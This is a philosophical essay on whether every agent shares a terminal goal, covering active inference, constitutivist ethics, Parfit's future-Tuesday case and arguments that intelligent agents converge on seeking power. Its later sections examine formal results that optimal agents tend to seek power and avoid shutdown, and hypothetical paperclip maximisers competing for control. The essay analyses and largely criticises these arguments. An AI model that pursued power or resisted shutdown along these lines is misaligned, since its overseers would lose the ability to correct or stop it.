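Levine compares active inference with expected utility theory by describing two agents in the same mathematical setting. Each has a model of how hidden states of the world produce observations and how its actions change those states. The utility maximiser updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Its goal is a utility function u(τ) over complete histories τ of states, observations and actions.

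The active predictor finds the best approximate belief it can by minimising free energy. Its goal is a probability distribution g over observations, and it chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

𝓕(π) = Σ_t E[−ln g(x_t)] − Σ_t I(z_t; x_t)

Here x_t is the observation at time t and z_t is the hidden state. The first sum is the expected surprise of future observations, judged by the goal. The second is the information that the agent expects those observations to give it about the hidden states. If we drop the second sum, the active predictor is a utility maximiser with

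u(τ) = Σ_t ln g(x_t)

This translation doesn't cover every utility function, because a utility maximiser can care about things it never observes. Suppose one machine wants paperclips to exist and another wants to see paperclips through its camera. A convincing photograph in front of the lens would satisfy the second, just as a thermostat switches off the heating when someone holds a match under its sensor. Since g concerns the agent's own observations, two active predictors with identical distributions share only the form of a goal.

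The information term also changes how an agent pursues its goal. Suppose g assigns probability 0.8 to cheese and 0.2 to bread, and a mouse can reliably get and recognise either. A utility maximiser with u = ln g always eats cheese. For an active predictor, this policy scores −ln 0.8, or 0.22, because the mouse learns nothing from a meal it was certain to have. If it chooses bread at random one time in five, its expected surprise rises to 0.50, but each meal provides 0.50 of information, so the score falls to 0. The active predictor therefore prefers the mixed diet. Sajid and colleagues make the general point that matching a distribution differs from maximising reward.

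For the same reason, the scale of utility matters here, unlike in expected utility theory. If we double u before converting it into probabilities, cheese gets 0.94 and bread 0.06, so the mouse eats bread only about one time in seventeen. As we keep multiplying u, the mouse gets closer to eating only cheese. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes this limit, in which preferences give probability only to the observations with the highest reward.

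The information term does not depend on g, so information is a more interesting candidate for a universal terminal goal than low surprise. A utility maximiser values information only as a means to better decisions, whereas an active predictor values it directly. When Sajid and colleagues removed the reward from a simulated environment, their active inference agent kept seeking information, but a standard reinforcement learner did not.

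However, information is a universal goal only among active predictors, and only because the formula includes it. In the same simulation, a reinforcement learner that kept track of its uncertainty also explored, so exploring does not show that an agent values information for its own sake. Levine describes the information term as a substitute that needs less computation than the planning a utility maximiser uses to work out what information is worth. A utility maximiser can also prefer ignorance, as when a reader would rather not know how a novel ends.

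## Goals built into the nature of action

In active inference, seeking information is part of what makes something a certain kind of agent. Constitutivists, philosophers who mostly work on ethics, make a similar but much more ambitious claim about action in general. They argue that having a certain aim is part of what makes something an action, so nobody can act without it. If they are right, every agent has that aim, whatever else it wants.

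### From chess to action

Constitutivists usually start with chess. Someone who moves the pieces legally but makes no effort to get checkmate, or at least a draw, isn't really playing. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, calls G a constitutive aim of an activity if every instance of the activity aims at G, and aiming at G is part of what makes something an instance of that activity. Players can have other aims too, and may pass up a win in two moves to try out a new strategy, but they stop playing chess if they give up on checkmate altogether.

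The general argument about action is:

1. Every action aims at A, and aiming at A is part of what makes it an action.
2. Every agent acts.
3. Therefore, every agent aims at A.
4. Anyone who aims at something has a reason to pursue it.
5. Therefore, every agent has a reason to pursue A.

Constitutivists mainly want to establish line 5. If it were true, everyone would have certain reasons for action, whatever they wanted, and this would not require moral facts that exist independently of agents. Line 3 is enough to establish a universal goal.

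However, the goal in line 3 need not be terminal. A professional who plays chess only for the prize money still aims at checkmate, but as a means to the money. So even if we find an aim in every action, we have to ask separately whether agents have it for its own sake.

Line 1 is also much harder to defend for action than for chess, which has rules and a definite way to win. Katsafanas asks what brushing one's teeth, robbing a shop and listening to a concert could have in common. Building a shared aim into the definition of action would be cheating. If we define driving as operating a vehicle lawfully, then every driver aims to stop at red lights, but we learn nothing about people who operate vehicles unlawfully. Constitutivists therefore try to start from a claim about action that nearly everyone accepts and derive the aim from it.

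### Making sense of oneself

The philosopher David Velleman begins with the fact, which Anscombe emphasised, that people normally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. Someone walking to the office does not need to study their feet to know where they are going. Velleman explains this by proposing that people want to know what they are doing. They form expectations about what they will do next, and this desire inclines them to fulfil those expectations.

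Katsafanas gives the example of wanting a cup of coffee. You would understand what you were doing if you poured yourself a cup, but not if you poured the whole pot down the sink, so your desire to understand yourself favours pouring the cup. Velleman concludes that intentional actions are behaviour caused by self-fulfilling expectations, and that every action therefore aims at self-understanding.

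This aim is probably terminal, since nothing in the theory suggests that people want to understand themselves only as a means to something else. But it is unusual because it mostly affects how people pursue their other goals. For example, you go to the kitchen because you want coffee, not because you want to understand yourself. Agents would also share only the form of the goal, since each would want to understand itself.

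A paperclip maximiser with this aim would still make paperclips. It knows that it wants them, so leaving a pile of steel unused would make little sense to it. But it would have two terminal goals, which could conflict. Suppose someone offers it a sealed program that will make it produce one extra paperclip through movements it won't understand. A machine that wants only paperclips would run the program, but an agent of Velleman's kind would be at least slightly reluctant.

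Velleman's argument does not rule out the machine without this reluctance. Such a machine could know what it was doing without observing itself or wanting self-knowledge, because it calculates each action before carrying it out. So even if Velleman has found the best explanation of how people know their own actions, that explanation may not apply to every possible agent.

Katsafanas raises another problem with Velleman's view that agents have more reason to do what gives them more self-understanding. Velleman's argument supports only the claim that agents want some self-understanding. A person can want to know about the Second World War and be satisfied with a popular history. Similarly, every agent might want to understand itself a little without caring about understanding itself well.

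### Becoming one agent

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, starts from the idea that an action belongs to a whole agent and not just to some part of it. A woman might want both to go for a walk and to keep working. She can step back from both desires and choose between them, but to do so she needs a principle, such as following her strongest desire or doing the honourable thing. Korsgaard argues that choosing on a principle is what unites a person's motives into a single agent, and that people therefore constitute themselves as agents by acting.

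On this view, some principles unify an agent more than others, and only Kant's categorical imperative does so fully. The categorical imperative is the requirement to act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. Korsgaard concludes that it governs every action.

As Katsafanas points out, this makes the categorical imperative a constitutive principle of action rather than a constitutive aim. A principle for choosing between ends is not itself an end, so strictly it is neither a terminal goal nor an instrumental one. If we treat becoming a unified agent as a goal, agents share only its form, because one agent's unity does not contribute to another's. The categorical imperative might lead to shared content, however. Korsgaard thinks we can derive "Enlightenment morality" from it, and agents who all followed that morality might all want, for example, a world in which nobody is a slave.

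It is difficult to show that every agent is committed to full unity. Read strictly, Korsgaard's argument implies that theft is not an action, because thieves do not follow the categorical imperative. She avoids this by saying that unity comes in degrees, so that a theft is a defective action. But then an agent needs only a little unity to act, and Katsafanas objects that being committed to acting does not commit an agent to acting well.

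The paperclip maximiser seems perfectly unified. It has no competing desires, and it makes every choice by one principle, which is to do whatever makes the most paperclips. Korsgaard could reply that the machine merely obeys this desire and has never stepped back to ask whether to act on it. But her argument concerns self-conscious agents, so it doesn't apply to a machine that cannot step back. A machine that can will presumably notice that keeping its principle leads to more paperclips than replacing it with the categorical imperative.

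### Approval and resistance

In a 2013 book, Katsafanas develops his own theory, arguing that every action he describes "aims jointly at agential activity and power".

The first of these aims is to be active, and Katsafanas argues that anyone who acts reflectively has it. Agents are active, in his sense, when they approve of what they are doing and would still approve if they knew more about the motives behind it. A man who deliberately snubs an acquaintance may be active, but a man who avoids the acquaintance out of an anxiety he hasn't noticed may not be, because he might disapprove of what he is doing if he learned about the anxiety.

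Katsafanas uses "power" to mean Nietzsche's will to power, which he reads as the search for resistance to overcome, not control over other people or resources. He argues that human actions come from drives, such as the sex drive, which aim at a kind of activity and not at a final result. Since no object satisfies a drive permanently, people keep looking for new objects and so for new difficulties. For instance, he says he aims not only to write his chapter but to write it in a way that creates difficulties to overcome.

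If this is right, people want resistance for its own sake, like a mountaineer who turns down a helicopter ride to the summit. But the goal depends on having other goals, since an obstacle has to stand in the way of something. Agents would also share only the form of this goal. For example, two chess players may each want to overcome a strong opponent, but they can't both win when they play each other.

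If a paperclip maximiser could make every possible paperclip by pressing a button, it would press it, because it doesn't value struggle for its own sake. Katsafanas bases the aim of seeking struggle on facts about human motivation, so the argument gives us no reason to expect that aim in a machine without drives. The machine might approve of its own actions, and still approve of them after learning that a careless engineer had chosen its goal. But it would examine its motives only if that helped it make paperclips.

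There is one constitutive aim that the maximiser clearly does have. Katsafanas, in *Constitutivism*, derives it from a very modest account of action:

1. To act is to aim to bring about some end.
2. Anyone who aims to bring about an end aims to take some of the necessary and available means to it.
3. Therefore, anyone who acts aims to take some of the necessary and available means to their end.

This is hard to deny, but it does not give agents a shared terminal goal. Taking the means to an end is instrumental by definition, and the means of getting paperclips differ from the means of getting cheese. We would learn more about what agents want from the richer aims, but it is much less clear that every agent has them.

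### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objects to the whole constitutivist strategy. Suppose we tell two people who are moving their rooks diagonally that they aren't playing chess. They can reply that they are playing a slightly different game, "shmess", and that the rules of chess don't concern them. Enoch similarly imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is constitutive of agency. If we tell it that it isn't an agent, it can answer that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent" and ask why it should become an agent.

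The constitutive aim cannot supply the reason, because the shmagent does not have that aim. Enoch concludes that the aim gives reasons only to those who already have a reason to be agents. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the comparison with a chess player in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move in the game, but the player should leave the building.

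In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency includes all other activities, since playing chess, giving it up and deciding whether to play are all things agents do. Second, it includes any attempt to question it. We can stop playing chess while we consider whether it is worthwhile, but we can't stop being agents while we consider whether agency is, because only agents weigh reasons. A shmagent that seriously asked for a reason would therefore already be an agent. If it merely made the right sounds, it wouldn't be raising an objection.

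Enoch replied in a second paper, *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), that the problem does not depend on whether anyone can consistently raise it. He imagines a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that writing papers is bad for the mind. She may be undermining herself, but if her argument is good, everyone else who writes papers still has to deal with it. Enoch also denies that an aim gains any authority from being inescapable. He describes a reluctant patriot who thinks patriotism is unjustified but can't help being moved by the national anthem. The patriot can still ask whether he should care about his country in this way, and may conclude that he should not.

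Silverstein agrees that inescapability is the wrong defence, because people escape agency whenever they fall asleep, and can do so deliberately by taking a pill. Having to act in order to take the pill doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to do something in an office in order to leave it doesn't make the office inescapable.

Silverstein's own defence depends on who is asking the question. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, as a soldier might before jumping on a grenade to save his comrades. But because the soldier is already an agent, the constitutive aim of agency determines the answer, even if the answer is to jump. Silverstein holds that a being that is not an agent cannot have reasons for action at all, because it cannot act for reasons. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what reasons squirrels have for what they do. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection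 to Constitutivism* likewise argues that agency can give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent.

Leffler (2019) argues that the objection remains unanswered because the usual reply overlooks shmagents that are already outside agency when they consider whether to be agents. Silverstein would say that such beings cannot consider reasons for action. So the dispute depends largely on whether a being can have a reason to do something that it cannot do for a reason.

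Silverstein's reply seems to show that constitutivists do not owe every imaginable being a reason to become an agent, but it does not help establish a universal goal. A shmagent is a counterexample to such a goal if it exists and is enough like an agent that we should have counted it as one, even if it never asks for reasons.

Ferrero accepts that there could be beings with no concern for the standards of agency, but sees no reason to expect them to behave much like agents. Silverstein thinks a shmagent would at best resemble an animal moved by its desires. The paperclip maximiser doesn't fit this description, because it could plan for decades, negotiate with steel suppliers and explain why one factory would be more productive than another. If agency requires only taking the means to one's ends, the machine is an agent, but we can't infer anything about what it ultimately wants from the aim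 it shares with other agents. If agency requires a desire for self-understanding or resistance, the machine is a shmagent that behaves very much like an agent.

Constitutivists can refuse to call the machine an agent, but then "every agent" covers fewer things. Ferrero allows that this kind of objection could count against a particular account of agency, while denying that it would defeat constitutivism in general. However, we need a particular account to identify a goal that all agents share.

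### Having a goal and having a reason to have it

Even if all agents had the same aim, it would not immediately follow that they had a reason to pursue it. That inference requires line 4 of the general argument, which Katsafanas calls Success. He tests Success with a terrorist who aims to kill large numbers of civilians. Success implies that the terrorist has a reason to build a bomb, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

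One alternative is that an aim gives someone a reason only if they already have a reason to do what they are doing. Constitutivists would then first have to show that there is a reason to act at all, which brings back Enoch's question. Another is that rationality requires people either to take the means to their aims or to give up the aims, so the terrorist could satisfy the requirement by giving up terrorism. This version suits constitutivists because agents cannot give up a constitutive aim while they continue to act, so they would have to take the means to it.

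Katsafanas himself defends line 4. He says that having an aim gives an agent a reason, and that the aim's being inescapable only ensures that everyone has that reason. An actor who means to trip can do it well or badly, whereas someone who trips by accident has not succeeded or failed at anything. On this view, an alcoholic who aims to have another drink has some reason to have it, though other reasons may outweigh that one.

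The actor's example shows that an aim sets a standard of success, but that may not be enough to give someone a reason. In *Constitutivism, Moral*, Ferrero gives the example of a perfect knife that someone might use to kill. The knife meets every standard for knives, but we may have good reason to destroy it. Katsafanas discusses Silverstein's objection that line 4 is itself a claim about reasons, so constitutivism cannot be the source of all reasons. Katsafanas replies that it could still be the source of some.

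Katsafanas thinks the remaining disagreement may be too basic for argument to resolve. Some philosophers believe we can always ask whether to pursue an aim, even an inescapable one. Others think the question is pointless if we have no alternative. The patriot example makes the first position more plausible. He cannot stop the anthem from moving him, but he can decide whether to wave a flag. An agent with an inescapable desire for self-understanding might likewise decide how much effort to put into satisfying it. Katsafanas also accepts that a constitutive aim could, in principle, provide reasons so weak that other reasons always outweighed them.

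A reason to pursue a goal is also different from a reason to have it. If line 4 is true, the paperclip maximiser has a reason to build factories, because factories help it make paperclips. This does not show that it has any reason to want paperclips.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

Some philosophers hold that reason can condemn an end even if it conflicts with none of the agent's other aims. The best-known example is Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. On Monday, he would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who suffers, and when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational because the fact that a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

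Hume would disagree, because he argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that a preference is contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose the wrong means. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Parfit's man has no false beliefs, so on Hume's view he is strange but not irrational. The preferences he has on Monday don't violate the utility axioms either, because the axioms restrict only the form of preferences.

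If he is irrational, the fault must lie in what he wants, not in how he chooses means. His preferences do change in a way that could cost him money, since on Monday he would pay to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to move it back. But if he plans well, he will foresee this and tell the surgeon on Monday to ignore any later request for a delay. He will then suffer terribly on Tuesday without having wasted any money by his Monday standards.

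The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), arguing that such people seem less obviously mistaken once we imagine in detail what they would have to be like. Her general view, as Katsafanas describes it, is that we can justify a value only by appealing to other values we hold, and that the only standard for the whole set is coherence. On this view, if the man's values are coherent, they are not mistaken.

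Most people probably share Parfit's reaction to the example, but this is weak evidence against Street. Nearly everyone who considers the case cares about their own pain on every day of the week, so Street's view predicts that they will find the man's preference absurd because it is absurd by their own values. Parfit's view predicts the same reaction.

If Parfit is right, there may be a goal that every agent ought to have, such as avoiding its own future agony, whatever day it falls on. Agents would share only the form of this goal, because each would want to avoid its own agony. The philosopher Michael Smith has tentatively suggested that rationality requires people to want there to be as much happiness as possible, for its own sake. Agents would share the content of that goal as well as its form. Smith's method is to adjust our judgements about particular cases and our general principles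 until they agree, so the result may depend on whose judgements we start with.

Whatever the goal was, some agents might still lack it. Katsafanas imagines a man called Allen who stands to inherit from his uncle, feels no sympathy for him and is sure he could get away with murder. All of Allen's motives favour killing the uncle, but most of us still want to say that he has a reason not to. If O(a, g) means that agent a ought to have terminal goal g, and T(a, g) that a does have it, the two claims are:

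∀a O(a, G)

∀a T(a, G)

The claim that every agent has a goal doesn't imply that every agent ought to have it, or the reverse. Everyone might have a goal that nobody ought to have, and Allen may lack a goal that he ought to have. If G is avoiding one's own future agony on every day, Parfit's example counts against the claim that every possible agent has G. The man in the example can be irrational only if he is an agent who lacks this goal, so if he is possible, not every possible agent has it.

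The two claims would coincide if we considered only fully rational agents and full rationality included wanting G. On Smith's proposal, for example, all fully rational agents would want as much happiness as possible. A paperclip maximiser without this desire would not be fully rational, however good it was at prediction and planning. But its lack of full rationality would not by itself give it a motive to change. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that only something that motivates an agent can explain what it intentionally does, and the machine's only motive is to make paperclips.

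## Power as a goal for every agent

In posts on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, Donatas Lučiūnas claims that every intelligent agent will end up seeking power, whatever goal it starts with. He argues that even a paperclip maximiser, which seems to have no motive to want anything except paperclips, would find that its own ignorance gives it one if it were sufficiently intelligent.

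### The argument from an unknown goal

Lučiūnas gives his shortest version in *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof*:

1. There is an intelligent agent.
2. It realises that it does not know what it does not know.
3. It concludes that there may be something it cares about without knowing it.
4. It therefore searches endlessly for what it cares about, which Lučiūnas equates with seeking power.

In *Alignment is not intelligent* he explains how the search leads to power. He imagines an intelligence that has no goal. Because it might have preferences later, it should choose actions that prepare it for as many of them as possible. This means keeping its options open, and he takes having more power to mean having more options. He thinks most of this reasoning also applies to an agent that already has a goal, and that once the agent understands the argument, its original utility function becomes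 irrelevant, much as intelligence overrides instinct. If he is right, the orthogonality thesis is false, because no highly intelligent agent would go on caring about paperclips.

For step 2, Lučiūnas cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern statements that formal systems can neither prove nor refute, and Fitch's paradox, which concerns truths that nobody could know. Neither result is about what agents want, but the step doesn't depend on them, since hardly anyone would claim an agent can be certain of everything about itself and its future.

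Step 3 is ambiguous. The unknown thing might be a goal the agent already has, as when a man discovers that he wanted his father's approval all along. It might be a goal the agent will acquire later. Or it might be something worth caring about, whether or not the agent ever cares about it. Lučiūnas seems to mean the last of these when he recommends sorting things into valuable, not valuable and unknown. But an agent with no interest in what is worth caring about has no motive to look for it. If he means a goal the agent will acquire later, his argument depends on whether agents must care now about what they will want later.

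### The cup-maker

Lučiūnas tests this in *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* with an agent whose terminal goal is to produce cups. The agent knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to producing paperclips. The only thing it can do is start a paperclip factory. Lučiūnas expects believers in the orthogonality thesis to say it will wait until its goal changes. He thinks an intelligent agent would start the factory now, because intelligence is the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes, and the agent knows that paperclips will soon be the desired outcome.

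One reader replied by imagining the agent's program as one that examines every option, picks the one that leads to the most cups, and chooses at random if several are equal. Every starting time for the factory leads to the same number of cups, so the program would start it today only by chance. The reader suspected that Lučiūnas was picturing a program that tries to make a variable called "utility" as large as possible, whatever that variable measures, which would be a different agent with a different goal.

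Lučiūnas answered that a program that only counts cups is not intelligent, because a smarter agent would notice that other things might be much more important than cups. But by the only standard this agent has, nothing is more important than cups. He also noted that paperclips have no negative value for the agent, and that after its goal changes, having some will be better than having none. This shows that starting early does no harm, but only because preparing doesn't reduce the number of cups in his example. If starting the factory used up the clay for one cup, the program would not start it.

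Lučiūnas offers two everyday comparisons. An air traveller should accept free checked baggage even without expecting to need it, and a wanderer who finds a mysterious object might carry it for a while to learn whether it is useful. Both choices are sensible, but they serve goals the people already have, such as comfort on the journey. Lučiūnas anticipates this reply and says there is no reason to limit the lesson to instrumental goals. But there is a reason to limit it, because the wanderer's existing goals explain why the object might be worth carrying, while nothing similar explains why a cup-maker should make sacrifices for paperclips.

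Another reader suggested that the cup-maker's goal never changes, because it has the single goal of making cups until 2025 and paperclips after that. The reader compared this to an order for "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue afterwards. An agent with such a goal would start the factory in good time, and there would be no conflict between its goal and its intelligence. Lučiūnas objected that the future is unpredictable. "Grue" might turn out to mean green, blue or even red, and he asked whether the agent would then work towards every possible goal. It would if its terminal goal were to get whatever it wants at the time, but this is a third goal, different from the other two:

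| Terminal goal | Would it start the factory for free? | Would it give up a cup to start it? | If engineers cancelled the change, would it still want paperclips next year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | Indifferent | No | No |
| Cups until New Year, then paperclips | Yes | Yes, for enough paperclips | Yes |
| Whatever it wants at the time | Yes | Yes, for enough paperclips | No |

Lučiūnas's conclusion holds for the agent in the bottom row. His opponents' main objection is that caring about one's future goals is already a goal, and that intelligence alone does not supply it. One of them imagined a kind person with a 1% chance of turning into a violent psychopath because of a genetic disorder. Such a person would warn their friends, not make notes on their weaknesses in case these became useful. But someone who hates chocolate and will love it tomorrow might buy some today, because they want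 to enjoy themselves on both days and only the means will change. A paperclip maximiser that was going to become a stamp maximiser at midnight would make as many paperclips as it could before then. It might then destroy itself so that its later self could not turn the paperclips into stamps.

Lučiūnas replied that the person in danger of becoming a psychopath might reasonably try to prevent it and also order some torture equipment in case they failed. He then considered a paperclip maximiser that will want happiness in a week. There are four possible outcomes, since it could want either paperclips or happiness and have either one. He thinks the two outcomes in which it has what it wants are better. But a paperclip maximiser would prefer the two in which it has paperclips, whatever it wanted at the time. An agent would rank the outcomes as Lučiūnas does only if it already wanted its desires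 to match its circumstances.

A less convincing objection was that an agent is irrational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard if its terminal goal changes. Their axioms restrict only the preferences an agent has at a given time, so they allow those preferences to change later.

### An average over possible goals

The argument is more persuasive as a calculation for an agent that does want to satisfy its future goal. Suppose the agent will learn which of the utility functions u₁, u₂, … it has, and that it now gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂, …. For each option a, let Vᵢ(a) be the highest expected utility, measured by uᵢ, that the agent could achieve after choosing a. It should then choose the option with the highest value of

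W(a) = Σ pᵢ Vᵢ(a)

Suppose an agent will learn tomorrow whether it wants cups, paperclips or stamps, each with probability 1/3. Today it can build either a factory that will make nine cups and nothing else, or a workshop that will make six of whichever it wants. If each wanted object is worth 1, the factory has an expected value of 1/3 × 9 = 3 and the workshop has an expected value of 6. The agent should build the workshop, which gives it more options.

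This result depends on the probabilities. If the agent thinks it will want cups with probability p, the factory is worth 9p and the workshop is still worth 6, so it should build the factory whenever p is above 2/3. An agent's uncertainty about its future goal does not determine these probabilities, and an agent that wants cups now might be fairly confident that it will want them tomorrow. Lučiūnas suggested that no agent can rule out an outcome of infinite utility, which would outweigh everything else however unlikely it was. But the agent cannot rule out infinitely bad outcomes either. Infinite utility also violates the continuity axiom, because any chance of an infinitely good outcome would be better than a cup, so no gamble on that outcome could be exactly as good as a cup.

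The calculation also needs a common scale for different goals. Multiplying a utility function by ten does not change the preferences it represents. But if each cup is worth 10 to an agent that wants cups, while paperclips and stamps are worth 1 to agents that want them, the factory has a value of 30 and the workshop 24. We could set every function's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, but this amounts to deciding how much each goal should count. The agent can avoid the problem only if one option is at least as good for every goal. For example, a workshop that could make nine of anything would be at least as good as the factory whatever the probabilities and scales.

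Even then, the agent must want to satisfy whichever goal it turns out to have. Lučiūnas tells a story about a crowd that has to choose among five alternatives. After several wise men have disagreed, a simple man recommends the alternative that leaves the most freedom to change the decision later. This is good advice for the crowd, because everyone in it already wants to find the best alternative, but it gives the program that counts cups no reason to do anything.

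Opposed goals can also cancel. Suppose a machine is equally likely to learn that it wants as many paperclips as possible or as few as possible. If it must fix the number n today, every choice has the same value:

½n + ½(−n) = 0

If the machine can instead have a dial that it will set anywhere from 0 to 100 tomorrow, the dial's value to it is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. In general, an agent that gives u and −u equal probability values a position at half the difference between the highest and lowest expected utilities it could bring about there, as measured by u. Such an agent has a reason to keep control even though it has no reason to prefer one fixed outcome to another. However, control itself conflicts with some possible goals. The machine might come to want to have left the world undisturbed, and its preparations would already have disturbed it.

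The calculation also doesn't support seeking power endlessly. An agent that learns its goal should start using its power to achieve it, and one that never stopped preparing would never make any cups, paperclips or stamps. Even if all these assumptions hold, power is only a means to the agent's terminal goal, which is to get whatever it comes to want. Agents with this goal would share only its form, since each would care about its own future wants.

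### Unknown to the observer

The same average can also describe a case where each agent knows its goal but an observer does not. The observer can then ask what most agents would do, and does not need to assume that agents care about goals they do not yet have.

Bostrom defends the instrumental convergence thesis, an informal claim of this kind. He writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates, including survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and the preservation of one's final goals. Most of these can increase an agent's power. But if agents tend to preserve their final goals, they will usually try to prevent the change that Lučiūnas expects them to prepare for.

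Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into mathematics. They work with the Markov decision processes of reinforcement learning, and define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, V* is the highest expected return the agent could get from s under R, and E is the average over that distribution. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Apart from these corrections, power is average optimal value, or how well an agent could do from s, averaged over the goals it might have.

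Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state the agent can never leave, such as being shut down, has a power of 1/2, the average reward for staying there. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, its power is 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

### Two doors

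Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single final state, A. The second leads to a hall from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. Only the final state matters, and each agent's utilities for the four states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

Each state is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, so a quarter of agents prefer A and take the first door, while the other three quarters take the second. The second door also gives more power, 3/4 compared with 1/2 for the first, because the largest of three such random numbers averages 3/4. It is a coincidence that the power behind the second door equals the share of agents that choose it.

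We can reach the same result by counting. If an agent's four utilities are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four states, and 18 of these put the 10 behind the second door. Turner and colleagues use rearrangements like these to define what "most" reward functions favour. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states and count how many versions favour each option. They prove that if an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, and could remain in at least two states other than shutdown, most versions lead it to avoid shutdown.

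A paperclip maximiser takes the first door if A has the most paperclips. The theorem allows for such agents, so it does not show that every agent seeks power, even as a means. The agents that take the second door do not share a terminal goal either, since a third of them want B, a third want C and a third want D. None of them would stay in the hall, but an observer who saw them only at the doors might conclude that they all wanted to be there, a mistake like the one the pseudo-terminal goals theorem predicts.

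The share of agents that take the second door also depends on the distribution we draw their goals from. If a manufacturer built 60% of all agents to prefer A, at most 40% would choose the second door. If B, C and D were almost the same, such as one room in three shades of white, most agents would value them about equally and only about half would choose the second door. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that power depends on the distribution too. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power possible. Counting rearrangements avoids choosing one distribution, but it weights every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, so some rearrangements are more likely than others.

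The move that leads to more power also isn't always the best one for most agents. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first move is best for only a third of agents. Power averages how well agents could do, so a state can have more power even when most agents would do better by going elsewhere. In this example, the more powerful state is a detour for most agents.

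### How strongly agents converge

Tarsney asks what we can predict about an agent if we know almost nothing about its goals. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome, and it maximises expected utility. Its utility function comes from an unknown distribution, about which Tarsney makes only three assumptions:

- swapping the utilities of different outcomes does not change how probable a utility function is;
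- every region of the space of utility functions, however small, has some chance of containing the agent's;
- the chance that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes is zero.

Suppose we rank positions in the tree, for example by how much power they give, and the agent must choose between two positions that differ in rank. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that meets the three assumptions.

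On the simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every gamble the other offers and at least one more. This ranking is strictly convergent, because the extra gambles can help some agents and cannot hurt any. It is not absolutely convergent, because a machine that can be set to make 0, 50 or 100 paperclips gives more power than one that always makes 50, but an agent that wants exactly 50 would be indifferent between them.

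Convergence is absolute if the stronger position extends the agent's options in every direction. Suppose the machine instead makes 0, 50 or 100 paperclips with equal probability. The paperclip maximiser, a paperclip minimiser and the agent that wants fifty will all prefer the dial. So will every other agent that cares only about the number of paperclips and is not indifferent among these three outcomes.

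This is consistent with the proof that no strict preference is common to all agents, because that proof concerned fixed gambles, and having the dial leads to a different outcome for each agent. The maximiser would set it to 100 and the minimiser to 0. Their preferences for power have the same form but different content, since each wants to hold the dial itself, and if there is only one dial, they will fight over it.

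Tarsney also applies the simplest ranking to survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing more. If a surviving agent could get the same result by doing nothing, it has every option a destroyed agent has, and usually others. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation. It fails for a paperclip maximiser whose parts would make more paperclips than it could produce by surviving.

Most real choices close some options and open others, so neither ranking applies. Tarsney therefore considers comparing positions after relabelling the outcomes, as we did when we compared one state behind the first door with three behind the second. Under this broader definition, having more power does not always make a position more popular. Suppose one option gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between a gamble with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and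 one with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels X and Y in the first option, it becomes one of the second option's two gambles, so the second option gives more power. Yet agents who prefer X to Y take the first option and those who prefer Y to X take the second, so half the agents choose each.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions can be convergent. An example with four outcomes and two positions shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with probability 1/6 each. The table gives the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can get in each position.

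| Utilities of the four outcomes | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it will choose the first position. An agent that is hard to please mainly wants the one good outcome, so it will choose the second. We therefore cannot say which position more agents will want without knowing something about their goals.

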